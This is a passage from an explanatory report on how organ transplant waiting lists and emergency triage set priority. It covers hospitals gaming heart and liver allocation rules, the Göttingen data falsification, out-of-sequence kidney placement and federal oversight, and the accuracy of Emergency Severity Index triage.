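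Some of those patients might have done well on drugs. *Outcomes of Use of Inotropes at Waitlisting Through Heart Transplantation* found that recipients on drugs alone did as well after surgery as those on devices, but it had no data on doses, and results after surgery leave out anyone who died waiting. But *Percutaneous Temporary Mechanical Circulatory Support as a Bridge to Heart Transplantation* describes six patients who were waiting for both a heart and a kidney until their kidneys recovered and they needed only a heart. If the Impella made that recovery possible, it also left six kidneys for other patients.

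A better test would be to remove the reward and see whether doctors still choose the device. If they do, they probably had medical reasons. Researchers would also need to compare patients using readings taken before treatment to find out whether the upgrades were deserved, because a doctor who is trying to raise a patient's priority can still be right about the patient's urgency.

### Tighter rules for hearts

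The committee considered moving the balloon pump to status 3 but decided this would be unfair to patients for whom it was the best treatment. Instead, it required hospitals to show that drugs had failed to stabilise the patient in the week before the pump went in. To renew the status after 14 days, hospitals must show they tried to wean the patient off the device while continuing the drugs. Emergencies are exempt from the initial drug requirement, and patients who develop a dangerous heart rhythm on the drugs do not have to try them again.

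The committee applied the rule to all temporary pumps inserted through a blood vessel, so that hospitals could not avoid it by switching devices. It exempted temporary pumps that need major surgery because it considered them too invasive for anyone to use just to gain priority. OPTN estimated that 65% to 83% of the earlier balloon-pump registrations would have failed the new test.

OPTN's board approved the rule in December 2023, but it did not take effect until 17 September 2025 because federal approval of the new forms was delayed (OPTN, 2025, minutes). By then the Impella had already overtaken the balloon pump. The committee expected exception requests to increase at first. The rule also has a medical drawback, because some doctors would have preferred to use a pump without trying high doses of drugs. Doctors also choose the drugs, so the rule's strength depends mostly on the blood pressure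 and heart readings that hospitals must also submit.

An earlier change in OPTN's rules, which made certain statuses harder to extend from October 2022, offers some evidence that paperwork affects hospitals' behaviour. *Amend Adult Heart Status Extension Requirements Two-Year Monitoring Report* (Kian and Lindblad, 2025) evaluated the change, and committee minutes (OPTN, 2025) report its main finding that extensions under the affected criteria fell by nearly 50%. Some hospitals may have moved patients to other criteria instead. Checks at renewal also miss most patients in status 2. In the 2023 study, half of them received a heart within about six days, well before the first renewal.

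Another approach is to give more priority to patients who use the safer alternative. OPTN's *Escalation of Status for Time on Left Ventricular Assist Device* (2025) announced a rule that moves stable LVAD patients to status 3 after six years with the device and status 2 after eight. Ahn, Attia and colleagues (2026) write in *Potential Impact of the OPTN Status Escalation Policy* that the rule is meant to help these patients get a transplant sooner, before complications occur.

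The rule probably comes too late to sway a doctor choosing between an LVAD and a temporary pump, because the priority it offers is six years away. *Complications and Status Upgrades among Adult Heart Transplant Candidates with Durable LVADs* (2025) found that nearly 40% of patients had a complication or a status upgrade within six years of receiving the device. Almost all the events in the study happened within that time, although short follow-up could explain part of this. The paper, which gives September 2026 as the rule's planned start date, also found that the rule would hardly have changed the makeup of the waiting list in June 2025.

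### False records and unnecessary treatment

Before MELD, some hospitals raised liver patients' priority by admitting them to intensive care. Polyak and colleagues call this fraudulent when there was no medical reason for it. In 2003 three Chicago hospitals settled civil claims by federal and state authorities that they had done this in the late 1990s. The University of Illinois paid $2 million, and Northwestern Memorial and the University of Chicago paid much smaller sums. The claims concerned false billing of public insurance programmes, so the legal injury was to the government rather than to the patients who lost their places.

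The data behind a MELD score can also be false. In 2012 a scandal broke at the university hospital in Göttingen, Germany, where staff had reported false data about liver patients, including dialysis that never took place. Because MELD assigns dialysis patients the maximum creatinine value, a false report of dialysis would have raised Martin's score from 22 to 32 under the original formula.

Prosecutors charged the head of the transplant programme with attempted manslaughter and with causing fatal bodily harm. A regional court acquitted him in 2015, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the acquittal in 2017. The courts condemned the false reports but did not find that he had intended the death of any patient he had moved down the list. It was also hard to show that a particular patient had died because another got a liver first. In 2013 Germany made knowingly false reporting about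 waiting patients a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, so prosecutors no longer need to prove that a false report caused a death.

The number of deceased donors in Germany fell from about 1,200 in 2011 to fewer than 900 in 2013. The scandal may not explain all of the decline, but a loss of trust on that scale can deprive far more patients of a transplant than the false reports did.

The false dialysis reports at Göttingen were a different problem from the American use of balloon pumps. An auditor can detect a false report of dialysis by checking the treatment records. When a hospital uses a balloon pump, the patient does receive the treatment and the blood pressure on the form may be accurate, so the auditor has to decide whether a reasonable doctor would have used the pump. Unnecessary treatment also puts the hospital's own patient at risk, whereas a false report harms only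 the patients who are overtaken. Admission to intensive care falls between the two, because the patient really is in the unit but the hospital may have invented the medical reason.

### Early listing, second lists and removals

Hospitals can build up waiting time by listing patients early, as liver and lung programmes once did, but the rules can limit the gain. Irene's first two years on the kidney list did not count towards her waiting time because her kidneys were still working too well.

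Anagnostides and colleagues object that stable patients who joined the waiting list early can outrank patients who decline quickly. They report that 14% of deaths in status 1, the highest tier for heart transplants, happened within a week of listing. But since 2018, patients who move up to status 1 have not been able to bring waiting time from lower tiers with them, so the objection applies better to the lower tiers.

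A patient can also register at more than one hospital. Of 50,097 adult heart candidates between 2010 and 2024, 2.16% did so, and 80.4% of them received a transplant, compared with 73.1% of the others. Their death rate on the list was 0.9%, compared with 5.9% for the others.

These figures exaggerate the advantage. Patients need time and reasonably good health to arrange a second evaluation, so those who die or receive a heart in the first few weeks hardly ever join a second list. Comparing patients who all registered at several hospitals removes part of this bias. The transplant rate was 76% among those whose hospitals were within 20 nautical miles of each other and 86% among those whose hospitals were more than 1,000 miles apart. Distant hospitals draw on different donors, which probably explains some of the difference, but patients who can travel that far may also be healthier or richer.

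Hospitals also have an incentive to remove patients from the list. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients rates hospitals on deaths among waiting patients, transplant rates and whether transplanted hearts still work after a year. A hospital with a poor rating can lose its insurance contracts. If a hospital removes a dying patient from the list as too sick, it may avoid having the death count against it, but the patient loses any chance of a heart.

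About a fifth of heart candidates left the list for reasons other than death or transplant. Hospitals described more than a third of these as too sick and put nearly another third under "Other". Some removals will have been justified, since surgery cannot help everyone. Colvin and colleagues report that deaths within six months of removal fell from 33% in 2013 to 11% in 2024. If hospitals were increasingly removing patients just before they died, that percentage would probably have risen. The figures don't include patients whom hospitals never listed for fear of hurting their ratings.

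### When changing an input pays

In machine learning, strategic classification is the study of rules that people can respond to by changing the information used to classify them. Suppose a committee puts every patient with a recorded urgency of at least 60 out of 100 in the top tier. A place there raises a patient's chance of surviving to transplant by 10 percentage points. Extra treatment can raise the recorded urgency, but each additional point adds half a percentage point to the risk of a fatal complication. A hospital acting in its patient's interest will give the treatment when

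10 > 0.5 × (60 − true urgency)

This applies to every patient whose true urgency is between 40 and 60. Below 40, the treatment's downsides outweigh the value of the place.

The committee could respond by raising the threshold to 80. Hospitals would then give extra treatment to patients between 60 and 80, and the top tier would again contain only people with a true urgency of at least 60. But a patient at 62 would take on 9 percentage points of extra risk to reach the tier that the original rule was meant to put him in. A stricter cut-off can improve the ranking while harming patients who were already urgent.

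A smooth score removes the sudden reward for crossing a cut-off. Suppose each extra point of recorded urgency raises the chance of survival by 0.2 percentage points, and adding it puts a burden on the hospital equivalent to 0.5 percentage points. No hospital then has a reason to inflate urgency. Under the cut-off, a patient at 59 gains 10 percentage points for the same burden. But if each point on the smooth score raises survival by 0.6 percentage points, hospitals have a reason to inflate every patient's urgency. The American lung score rises steeply for the sickest patients, so hospitals have the most reason to inflate their scores. The evidence from liver allocation is also mixed. MELD is mostly a smooth score, but its rule for dialysis creates a large jump, and dialysis was one of the inputs falsified in Göttingen.

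Anagnostides and colleagues also recommend relying more on inputs that are hard to manipulate. The change to MELD is the best evidence for this, because admitting a liver patient to intensive care no longer raised the patient's priority. But blood tests can be manipulated too. Polyak and colleagues note that creatinine can change from day to day when doctors drain fluid from the abdomen or give drugs to remove it, and that results differ between laboratories. A hospital could therefore test at a favourable moment. The six characteristics that improved predictions for heart patients include two that hospitals can influence: being on a ventilator and being willing to accept a heart from a donor declared dead by circulatory criteria.

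An input that hospitals can change may be worth leaving out even if it carries useful information. Suppose a score that includes devices would order 80% of pairs of patients correctly without manipulation, but only 70% with it. A score without devices that orders 75% correctly is then the better choice, although it would do worse in a test on records from before hospitals adapted.

Random audits deter manipulation by attaching an expected penalty to it. In the example, the patient at 59 gains a net 9.5 percentage points. If auditors examine one case in twenty and always detect manipulation, the penalty must be worth at least 190 percentage points to offset that gain, or nineteen times the value of the place. Anagnostides and colleagues cite theoretical work in which a few checks are remarkably effective, but such results require auditors who can recognise a violation and impose a large enough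 penalty.

The practical evidence is more limited. After the Göttingen scandal, auditors inspected all 24 German liver programmes and found serious irregularities at four, so audits can at least uncover false records. In the United States, the share of organs placed out of sequence fell from 20% in 2024 to 9% by early 2026, after federal officials began scrutinising it. Organisations can therefore respond quickly to scrutiny, but a doctor's choice of pump may be harder to scrutinise, because the match run records skipped patients and the reason for choosing a pump may not be recorded anywhere.

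Penalties are easiest to justify for false records, because a hospital knows when it has falsified one and innocent doctors have little to fear. Auditors are more likely to err when they judge treatment decisions. If they wrongly penalized even a few justified uses of a pump, doctors might hesitate to use one on a patient in shock, and the urgent patients status 2 is meant to protect would be the most likely to suffer.

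## Exceptions and skipped patients

A doctor who thinks the rules underestimate a patient's urgency can openly request an exception instead of changing the treatment to raise the patient's priority. If it is granted, the patient ranks higher on every match run until the exception expires. An organ procurement organization can also skip the next patients on a match run to place an organ quickly, and those patients lose their chance at that organ. Skipping usually depends more on which hospital will accept the organ than on the patients' urgency.

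### Who decides on an exception

For livers, the hospital requests an exception in writing, stating the score it wants and the clinical reasons. If the patient meets published criteria for certain conditions, the software grants a standard score without a vote. Other requests go to the National Liver Review Board, which sends each one to five volunteer transplant doctors chosen at random. Separate panels handle adults with liver cancer, adults with other conditions, and children. Hospitals can appeal a refusal, and they must renew most exceptions every three months.

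Before May 2019, eleven regional boards reviewed exception requests. They approved most of them, but approval rates differed between regions, and some boards had their own criteria for conditions that the national rules did not cover. Two patients with the same illness could therefore receive different scores. Board members also came from hospitals that competed for the same livers. A member might approve a rival hospital's weak request, hoping for the same favor later, or refuse a good one to protect a patient at their own hospital. Since then, reviewers have been drawn from the whole country, which weakens both motives.

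Heart exceptions work differently because the American heart rules use tiers. A hospital may, for example, request status 2 for a patient, arguing that a balloon pump would not help a stiff or thickened heart. Doctors from another region review the request only after the hospital has moved the patient up. Since the median time to transplant in status 2 is about ten days, a patient can receive a heart before the reviewers decide. Waiting for them could be fatal, and they approve the great majority of requests anyway. A stricter board would also give doctors who expect a refusal more reason to insert a pump.

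### Liver cancer: too many points, then fewer

MELD can miss the danger from a spreading tumour, so from 2002 OPTN gave liver cancer patients a higher score. Patients with one tumour of two to five centimetres, or two or three tumours of no more than three centimetres each, got 29 points. Patients with a single smaller tumour got 24. The scores rose every three months while the patient waited.

Suppose Colin has a three-centimetre tumour, but his liver works well enough for a MELD score of 9. Under the 2002 rules he would have joined the list with 29 points, ahead of Martin, whose failing liver gave him 22. Colin's 29 points were based on an assumed chance of about 30% that he would become untreatable within three months. Tumours grew more slowly than expected, and cancer patients' share of transplants rose sharply. OPTN cut the score for tumours like Colin's to 24 in 2003 and 22 in 2005.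 It cut the score for the smallest tumours to 20 in 2003 and stopped giving points for them in 2004.

The regular score increases still moved stable cancer patients ahead of people whose livers were failing. In October 2015, OPTN therefore made cancer patients wait six months before their scores were raised to 28. It also capped their scores at 34, just below the 35 needed for priority across a whole region.

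The delay also gave doctors time to see how a tumour behaved. A cancer that spreads within six months would probably have returned after a transplant, so a liver is better used for a patient whose tumour stays stable. Waiting time therefore provides medical information that it doesn't in an ordinary queue. The delay harms patients whose tumours were curable at the start but grew too large while they waited.

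Since 2019, most cancer patients have received a score three points below the median at which patients in the area get a liver. If that median is 29, Colin gets 26, and waiting longer doesn't raise his score. He ranks ahead of Martin but behind a patient with a score of 27 from blood tests alone. Since 2022, OPTN has based the median on hospitals around the donor, so Colin's score can differ from one match run to the next.

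Cancer patients' share of liver transplants has fallen since the national board began. The board's contribution is hard to determine because the scoring changed at the same time, distance circles followed nine months later, and then the pandemic began. The British benefit score erred in the opposite direction and at first gave some cancer patients almost no priority. In both countries, the error became obvious only after the rule had been used to allocate livers for a year or more.

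### Sarah Murnaghan and the age limit for adult lungs

In the spring of 2013 Sarah Murnaghan, a ten-year-old with cystic fibrosis, was close to death at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. The Lung Allocation Score applied only to patients aged 12 and over. Younger children had priority for lungs from child donors, but few became available. These children could receive adult lungs only after the adults and adolescents in the area had been offered them, however urgent the child's case.

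Sarah's parents campaigned publicly and sued. The health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, declined to intervene, arguing that no individual should pick who lives and who dies. On 5 June a federal judge, Michael Baylson, ordered Sebelius to temporarily suspend the age rule for Sarah. The next day he issued a similar order for another child at the hospital.

Sarah's family argued that the age rule had overridden urgency. Surgeons can trim adult lungs to fit a child, so size alone did not justify the barrier, and federal regulation requires allocation by medical criteria. Defenders of the age rule replied that too few young children had received transplants to show that the adult score worked for them, and that transplanting trimmed lungs carries extra surgical risk. Critics also objected to the court's role, because the judge heard from Sarah's family but not from the unidentified patients who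 might lose donor lungs to her. Patients whose families could not attract reporters or hire lawyers had no comparable way to seek an exception.

Sarah received adult lungs on 12 June. They failed almost at once, and surgeons gave her a second pair three days later. She went home in August. The failed first transplant does not prove whether the order was right. Neither does her survival, since other patients might have lived with either pair.

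OPTN kept the age limit but created an exception. From 10 June 2013 a hospital could ask a national lung board to rank a child under 12 alongside adolescents and adults, and OPTN made this permanent a year later. Few hospitals used the exception, so there is little evidence on whether it saved lives. In 2023 the composite score replaced the separate treatment of children under 12 with a published weight that gives every candidate under 18 an extra 20 points. This is more priority than the plaintiffs in the lawsuit sought.

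### Why organizations skip names

Exceptions change the order before an organ becomes available, whereas skipping happens while the organ is deteriorating. According to GAO's *Organ Transplantation* (2026), the first transplant programme on the match run generally has an hour to respond to an offer, and the next has 30 minutes. If 20 programmes used their full time one after another, the offers would take ten and a half hours. Organizations can shorten this by notifying several programmes in advance, but a usable kidney can still go unused after many refusals.

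An organization may then call a transplant centre that often accepts difficult organs. The centre can give the kidney to any of its patients, regardless of rank (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026, *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*). The hospitals the organization skipped may never learn that a kidney was available.

Whether skipping patients is worthwhile depends on how many kidneys would be placed without it. Suppose that going straight to a willing centre would place 90 of 100 kidneys in time. If offers in the proper order would place 50, skipping adds 40 transplants, but up to 50 patients lose a kidney they would have received. If offers in order would place 85, skipping adds only five transplants, and up to 85 patients lose one.

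New performance rules made organ procurement organizations more eager to avoid unused organs. The Congressional Research Service describes two main measures, the donation rate and the transplantation rate. Organizations that do badly can lose their federal certification. The American Society of Nephrology points out, however, that transplant centres' own ratings encourage them to accept only the best kidneys. AOPO, the procurement organizations' trade association, defends skipping patients as a "rescue pathway" for organs that centres would otherwise leave unused.

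Distance circles for kidney allocation took effect at about the same time as the new measures. *The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and targeted kidney utilization decisions* notes that researchers have blamed both for the rise in skipping. Since both applied nationwide, national trends cannot show how much each contributed.

### From rare to routine

OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* defines the practice as offering, accepting or transplanting an organ in a way that departs from the match run and is inconsistent with OPTN policy. Analysts identify it from the codes that organizations enter when they bypass a patient. Estimates differ because some organizations enter a general code and type the reason in a note, so Yu and colleagues also searched those notes for words such as "aggressive" and "open offer".

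*Health Equity*, a blog by the law firm Hooper Lundy, reports a national study in which out-of-sequence kidney transplants rose from 342 (2% of the total) in 2020 to 2,927 (16%) in 2023. Yu and colleagues searched more broadly and found 3,489 in 2023, which would be about 19% of the same total. The share they found for 2024 was 22.6%.

Wilkerson (2025), in *AOOS Workgroup Update*, reports that allocation out of sequence (AOOS) across all organs rose from about 1% in 2019 to about 18% in 2024. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* gives rates of 19% for 2024 and 15.2% for June 2025. The rate had fallen to 9% by early 2026.

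*Contemporary prevalence and practice patterns of out-of-sequence kidney allocation* found that the share of kidneys placed out of sequence in 2022 and 2023 ranged from 0% to 43% across organizations, and that five organizations accounted for 29% of the cases. For livers, ConsultantLive reports a range of 3.5% to 40.2%. Some organizations recover more difficult organs or have more cautious hospitals nearby, but a patient's chance of being passed over also depended on local practice.

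### Two kidneys from one donor

It is hard to tell whether an organization skipped patients because a kidney was poor. Yu and colleagues addressed this by studying 4,313 donors who each had one kidney placed in order and the other out of order. Both kidneys shared the donor's age, medical history and cause of death.

| | Kidney placed in order | Kidney placed out of order |
|---|---|---|
| Median position of the recipient on the match run | 9 | 462 |
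| Median time in cold storage | 19.4 hours | 24.1 hours |
| Median distance travelled, nautical miles | 122 | 164 |
| Recipients who had not started dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Median time on dialysis, among those who had | 4.7 years | 2.7 years |
| Black recipients | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| Female recipients | 43.1% | 33.9% |
| Recipients with private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |

Organizations began skipping patients much earlier, with the median position of the first skipped patient for these kidneys falling from 393 in 2020 to 28 in 2024. By position 28, only about ten centres had received an offer. If the aim was to find a willing surgeon quickly, the centre that had just accepted the first kidney was an obvious one to call, but only 15% of the second kidneys went there in 2024.

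Some of this has innocent explanations. A centre may not want to take the same risk twice, and one kidney can have an injury or an awkward blood vessel that the other lacks. Right kidneys, which have a shorter vein and can be harder to implant, made up 58% of those placed out of order. The national data do not record such problems. But these cases increased 17-fold in four years, and damage to a single kidney is unlikely to have become that much more common.

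The recipients had spent less time on dialysis partly because the list is ranked mainly by waiting time, so people far down it have usually waited less. Insurance, by contrast, plays no part in the ranking, although people with private insurance may also reach the list earlier. The centre's freedom to choose among its patients may have widened the gap. In any case, these kidneys went to people other than those who had waited longest, without any finding that the recipients' need was more urgent.

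Patient and kidney survival did not differ significantly between the two groups, so the longer storage did no detectable harm, but letting the centre choose the recipient did not improve results either.

### Did fewer organs go to waste?

The main defence of skipping is that it saves organs. Kidney discards rose between 2020 and 2023 as skipping became more common, but this alone is weak evidence against that defence, because procurement organizations were also recovering more organs from older and sicker donors. Even more organs might have gone unused if every offer had followed the match run.

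A comparison between organizations is more informative. Lynch (2025), in *HRSA Feedback on the OPTN's Proposed AOOS Remediation Plan*, quotes a finding by Mohan and colleagues that discards did not change differently at organizations whose skipping increased more. But if the organizations that skipped most had also taken on the most difficult kidneys, the two effects on discards could have cancelled out.

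The recent fall in skipping provides another test. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026) compares the year to October 2024 with the year to October 2025. The table lists kidneys from longest-lasting to shortest-lasting.

| KDPI of the transplanted kidney | Out of order, year to October 2024 | Out of order, year to October 2025 |
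|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 8.0% | 5.6% |
| 21–34% | 13.5% | 9.5% |
| 35–85% | 24.8% | 20.4% |
| 86–100% | 29.6% | 30.7% |
| All | 20.2% | 16.8% |

Over the same period, the share of recovered kidneys that surgeons transplanted rose from 70% to 72%. Organizations cut back on skipping patients mainly for better kidneys and continued to skip them for the worst kidneys, where skipping is easiest to justify. We would expect this if much of the earlier skipping had been unnecessary.

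The comparison is limited because OPTN changed the KDPI formula between the two years, which moved some kidneys into different bands. Organizations also recovered about 1,200 fewer kidneys, and if they left more poor-quality ones unrecovered, the share used would have risen anyway. Total transplants fell slightly despite fewer discards. Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026) links a dip in kidney donation to wider scrutiny of the transplant system, including reports of unsafe conduct by procurement organizations.

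### The federal directive

HRSA and OPTN had been corresponding about skipping since August 2024. OPTN (2024) acknowledged the practice and argued that it was sometimes necessary to get an organ transplanted. On 21 February 2025 the health secretary directed OPTN to tighten its definitions, enforce the match run, make expedited placement more transparent and show the public how often patients were skipped.

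The legal dispute concerned a clause in the federal transplant rule that allows departures from the usual order to avoid wasting an organ. HRSA says that only transplant centres can use it, for instance when an organ has arrived and the intended recipient is too ill for surgery, and that procurement organizations cannot use it to skip patients. But OPTN pointed out that the Medicare agency had cited the same clause when it told procurement organizations that the allocation system was no excuse for failing to place a usable organ. Both statements can be true, but then procurement organizations are responsible for a result they have limited power to bring about.

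OPTN's plan of March 2025 would have taken 19 to 36 months to produce new rules on offers, including rules that let organizations skip patients in limited circumstances. In July, Lynch, who headed HRSA's transplant branch, asked for 90-day phases instead. He rejected OPTN's suggestion to review only organizations with more than a certain rate of unexplained skips, because "there should be no acceptable threshold for non-compliance". He also told OPTN to hold off on an expedited route for kidneys until it could show how the route would work once members followed the existing rules.

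On 27 August 2025 the health department launched a public dashboard. HRSA's *HHS Expands Oversight of Organ Transplant System with New Surveillance Tool* describes it as showing possible cases by organization and period. HRSA also produces confidential monthly reports for OPTN. A published example, HRSA's *Sample OPO Allocation Compliance Report*, compares an organization with national medians and shows how many hospitals received an offer before the first skip and which hospitals benefited most.

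Skipping then fell quickly, although the records may exaggerate the fall. HRSA (2025) had warned in June that organizations might move to practices outside the new definition. A December letter from HRSA (2025) describes one such practice, the "open offer". A hospital accepts an organ for one patient and then gives it to a backup candidate, and the organization changes the first patient's recorded "yes" to "no". This hides the change of recipient, because the hospital appears to have declined the organ for the first patient.

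The OPTN board's working group has drafted a definition that requires an offer to be electronic, time-stamped and tied to a particular patient. OPTN reported in April 2026 that parts of the group's work were still in development or on hold, including some that depended on new software. In May 2026, HRSA published a proposal to change the matching data that hospitals and organizations submit (Federal Register, 2026). Organizations must still make offers in the order of the match run.

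### Discretion or a fixed trigger

Joel Adler, a transplant surgeon who worked on the study of paired kidneys, told HCPLive that hardly anyone disputes the need for a rescue route. People disagree about when it should be used. Organizations have decided this for themselves, which lets them respond to a damaged organ or a cancelled flight, but also lets them favour familiar hospitals. It is hard to tell afterwards whether a decision was justified or merely convenient.

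A fixed trigger would allow kidneys to be placed out of order only after a set number of refusals or hours in cold storage. OPTN has considered both kinds of trigger. In the study of 2022 and 2023, only a third of the kidneys placed out of order had been declined 100 times or more, so a trigger at 100 refusals would have prevented or delayed about two-thirds of those placements.

The number of refusals is a crude measure, however. One cautious hospital with 90 patients near the top of a match run can produce 90 refusals in a single decision, while ten hospitals with one patient each produce only ten. Hours in storage measure the danger more directly, but an organization that wanted to skip patients could delay until the limit passed. A single time limit would also come too late for some poor kidneys and too early for good ones. A better trigger would combine storage time, the number of separate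 hospitals that have refused, and the quality of the kidney.

Some skipping could become part of the ordinary ranking. *Fixing a Mismatch* proposes offering kidneys from older donors to older patients nearby first, because these kidneys often go unused after hours of refusals elsewhere. Patients could then see the rule and object to it before it affected them.

The working group has also discussed "concurrent acceptance", in an outline presented to the board in January 2026 and recorded by OPTN. Once a kidney qualified for the faster route, several hospitals would assess it at the same time, and it would go to the highest-ranked patient whose hospital accepted it. Twenty hospitals with an hour each could answer in one hour instead of ten and a half. Most of them would assess a kidney they did not get, but a patient would lose it to someone lower on the list only if their own hospital declined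 it or failed to answer in time.

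## Triage in emergency departments and intensive care

A triage nurse in an emergency department has a few minutes to assess a patient, usually without a diagnosis, whereas a transplant team can follow a patient's decline for months. According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which sorts patients into five levels of priority, from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent).

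### Four questions on arrival

The nurse first checks whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing or an emergency drug, and if so assigns level 1. Otherwise, the nurse assigns level 2 if the patient is at high risk, which includes being likely to deteriorate, newly confused or in severe pain.

For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many kinds of resource each patient will need. Blood and urine tests together count as one resource, however many there are. A physical examination, tablets and crutches do not count. Patients who need two or more resources go into level 3, those who need one into level 4, and the rest into level 5.

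Finally, the nurse checks vital signs. An adult with a pulse above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or a blood oxygen level below 92% may move up to level 2. In one of the handbook's examples, a 28-year-old woman has abdominal pain and had her last period eight weeks ago. She would otherwise be in level 3, but her pulse of 120 and low blood pressure could mean internal bleeding from an ectopic pregnancy, so she moves up.

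The third question concerns workload, and the others concern urgency. Among stable patients, those who need more tests rank higher. If waiting harmed all these patients equally, the cμ rule would do the opposite, because it favours those who are quicker to treat. Some hospitals avoid the conflict by sending simple cases to a separate fast-track area.

The current version of ESI drops two questions from the high-risk step because nurses in crowded departments tended to set the triage level by how many beds were free. Supply can be a good reason to change who goes next, as in the two-patient rule. But if the level already reflects supply, the next nurse can't tell from it how ill the patient is.

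### Waiting behind more urgent patients

*Sociodemographic Disparities in Queue Jumping for Emergency Department Care* (Sangal, Su and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual order as "acuity-based first come, first served". A free bed goes to the most urgent patient waiting, and patients at the same urgency level are taken in order of arrival. Arrival order decides a great deal because many patients share a level. In the 5.3 million visits examined in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023), 61% of patients were in level 3.

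Doctors see patients in the lower triage levels only when nobody in a higher level is waiting. Suppose Dev arrives with a sprained wrist and is placed in level 4. One doctor sees three patients an hour, and two higher-priority patients are already waiting. If nobody else came, Dev would wait 40 minutes. But if higher-priority patients keep arriving at an average of 1.5 an hour, his expected wait is 80 minutes, and at 2.7 an hour it is six hours and 40 minutes. At three an hour or more, his expected wait has no limit, because higher-priority patients arrive at least as fast as the doctor can see them.

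Less urgent patients may be seen during an emergency department's quiet hours, and some give up and go home. If priority rose the longer a patient waited, those who stayed would eventually reach the front of the queue, but the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) does not count waiting time.

Staff do not always follow the official order. Sangal and colleagues studied 314,763 visits to two emergency departments between 2017 and early 2020. In 29% of visits, staff passed over the patient at least once for someone less urgent, or for someone at the same level who had arrived later. After adjustment for urgency, crowding and other factors, they passed over patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, 11% more often than privately insured patients. They also passed over both Black and Hispanic patients 5% more often than white patients, and Spanish speakers 6% more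 often than English speakers.

There were probably good reasons for some of this queue-jumping. Level 4 patients made up 20% of visits but 68% of the visits in which someone went ahead of a more urgent patient, as would be expected if they were seen sooner when a fast-track room was free. Such reasons are less likely to explain the gaps by race and insurance, because the gaps remained after adjustment. Sangal and colleagues found no significant gaps among the most urgent 3% of patients, although gaps are harder to detect in a much smaller group.

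### Target times and reassessment

The Australasian, Canadian and Manchester triage scales set a target waiting time for each urgency level, but the Emergency Severity Index does not. The Australasian targets range from immediate treatment to treatment within two hours.

A time limit gives patients like Dev some protection, but it does not add doctors. It can also distort the order in which patients are seen when a department is too busy to meet every target. Suppose the limit is 60 minutes, and one patient has waited 70 minutes and another 55. A hospital judged on the share of patients it sees in time has an incentive to treat the second patient first, because the first has already passed the limit.

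Reassessment helps patients who get worse in the waiting room. Under ESI, a nurse can raise a patient's level before a doctor has seen them and should record the reason. The handbook does not allow nurses to lower a level, and it warns that colleagues sometimes press them to do so when the department is full. The ban protects patients from that pressure, but someone who improves while waiting keeps a priority they no longer need.

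### How often the level is wrong

To measure errors, Sax and colleagues compared each patient's triage level with the care that followed. They counted a level 3 patient as under-triaged if the patient turned out to need a lifesaving treatment or certain critical drugs, and a level 2 or 3 patient as over-triaged if the visit used fewer than two resources. By these definitions, nurses at 21 hospitals in northern California chose the wrong level for 32.2% of adult visits between 2016 and 2020, under-triaging 3.3% and over-triaging 28.9%.

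The total overstates how badly nurses performed because it relies on hindsight. A patient with alarming chest pain who turns out to need only one kind of test counts as over-triaged, even if the nurse was right to be cautious. Sax and colleagues also counted more serious errors separately. About 1.1% of all visits involved serious under-triage, and in 7% a patient assigned to level 2 or 3 needed no resources.

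Under-triage looks more worrying among patients who turned out to be critically ill. Nurses had put about a third of them in levels 3 to 5. A common cause was low blood sugar that needed concentrated glucose, so Sax and colleagues suggest flagging patients who take insulin or similar drugs. All these figures come from version 4 of ESI, and version 5 may do better.

*Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index* (Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies that mostly defined critical illness by early death or admission to intensive care. *Exploring an AI-driven dynamic triage system for real-time patient risk reassessment* reports that, in what appears to be the same analysis of 510,777 patients, the index identified 82% of those who were critically ill. The definition of critical illness probably explains part of the difference from the Californian result.

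In California, nurses under-triaged 4.0% of visits by Black patients and 3.1% of visits by white patients. After adjustment, Black patients had an 18% higher risk of under-triage and a 5% higher risk of over-triage than white patients. Raising all Black patients' urgency levels would therefore reduce under-triage but increase over-triage.

The evidence on language is mixed. Adults in California whose main language was not English had a slightly lower risk of under-triage. But in *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department*, which covers 74,564 behavioural health visits, nurses under-triaged 10.4% of visits by patients who preferred Spanish and 8.3% of visits by those who preferred English. These percentages are not adjusted for other differences. Over-triage was far more common than under-triage in that study too, at 57% of visits.

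Findings for older patients also depend on the measure. Sax and colleagues found that people over 80 had a lower adjusted risk of under-triage than young adults. Nguyen (2026), in *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index*, instead counted deaths and early admissions to intensive care in 418,025 stays at one American hospital. Patients aged 80 or over had almost twice the risk of these outcomes as patients aged 18 to 64 at the same triage level. This weakens the case for treating patients within a level in order of arrival, because an 85-year-old and a 40-year-old who are both in level 3 may not be similar enough for the earlier arrival to go first.

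Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, examined whether triage errors delay treatment. They studied 5,929 patients with one of three emergencies and classed 37% as under-triaged, although most of the 5,929 had been assigned to triage level 1 or 2.

| Condition | Delay linked to under-triage |
|---|---|
| Bleeding around the brain | 2 minutes for a scan order, 33 for blood pressure drugs |
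| Tear in the main artery | 9 minutes for a scan order, 18 for a beta-blocker, 64 for leaving the department |
| Major heart attack | Under 1 minute for a heart tracing or blood test order |

The hour's delay for patients with a torn artery could be fatal, since some studies found that the most dangerous tears kill 0.5% to 2% of patients for every hour after symptoms begin. Heart attack patients lost almost no time because nurses at these hospitals quickly ordered a heart tracing for anyone with suspicious symptoms, whatever their triage level. A fast test for one dangerous condition can protect patients from an inaccurate ranking.

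### Intensive care before and during the pandemic

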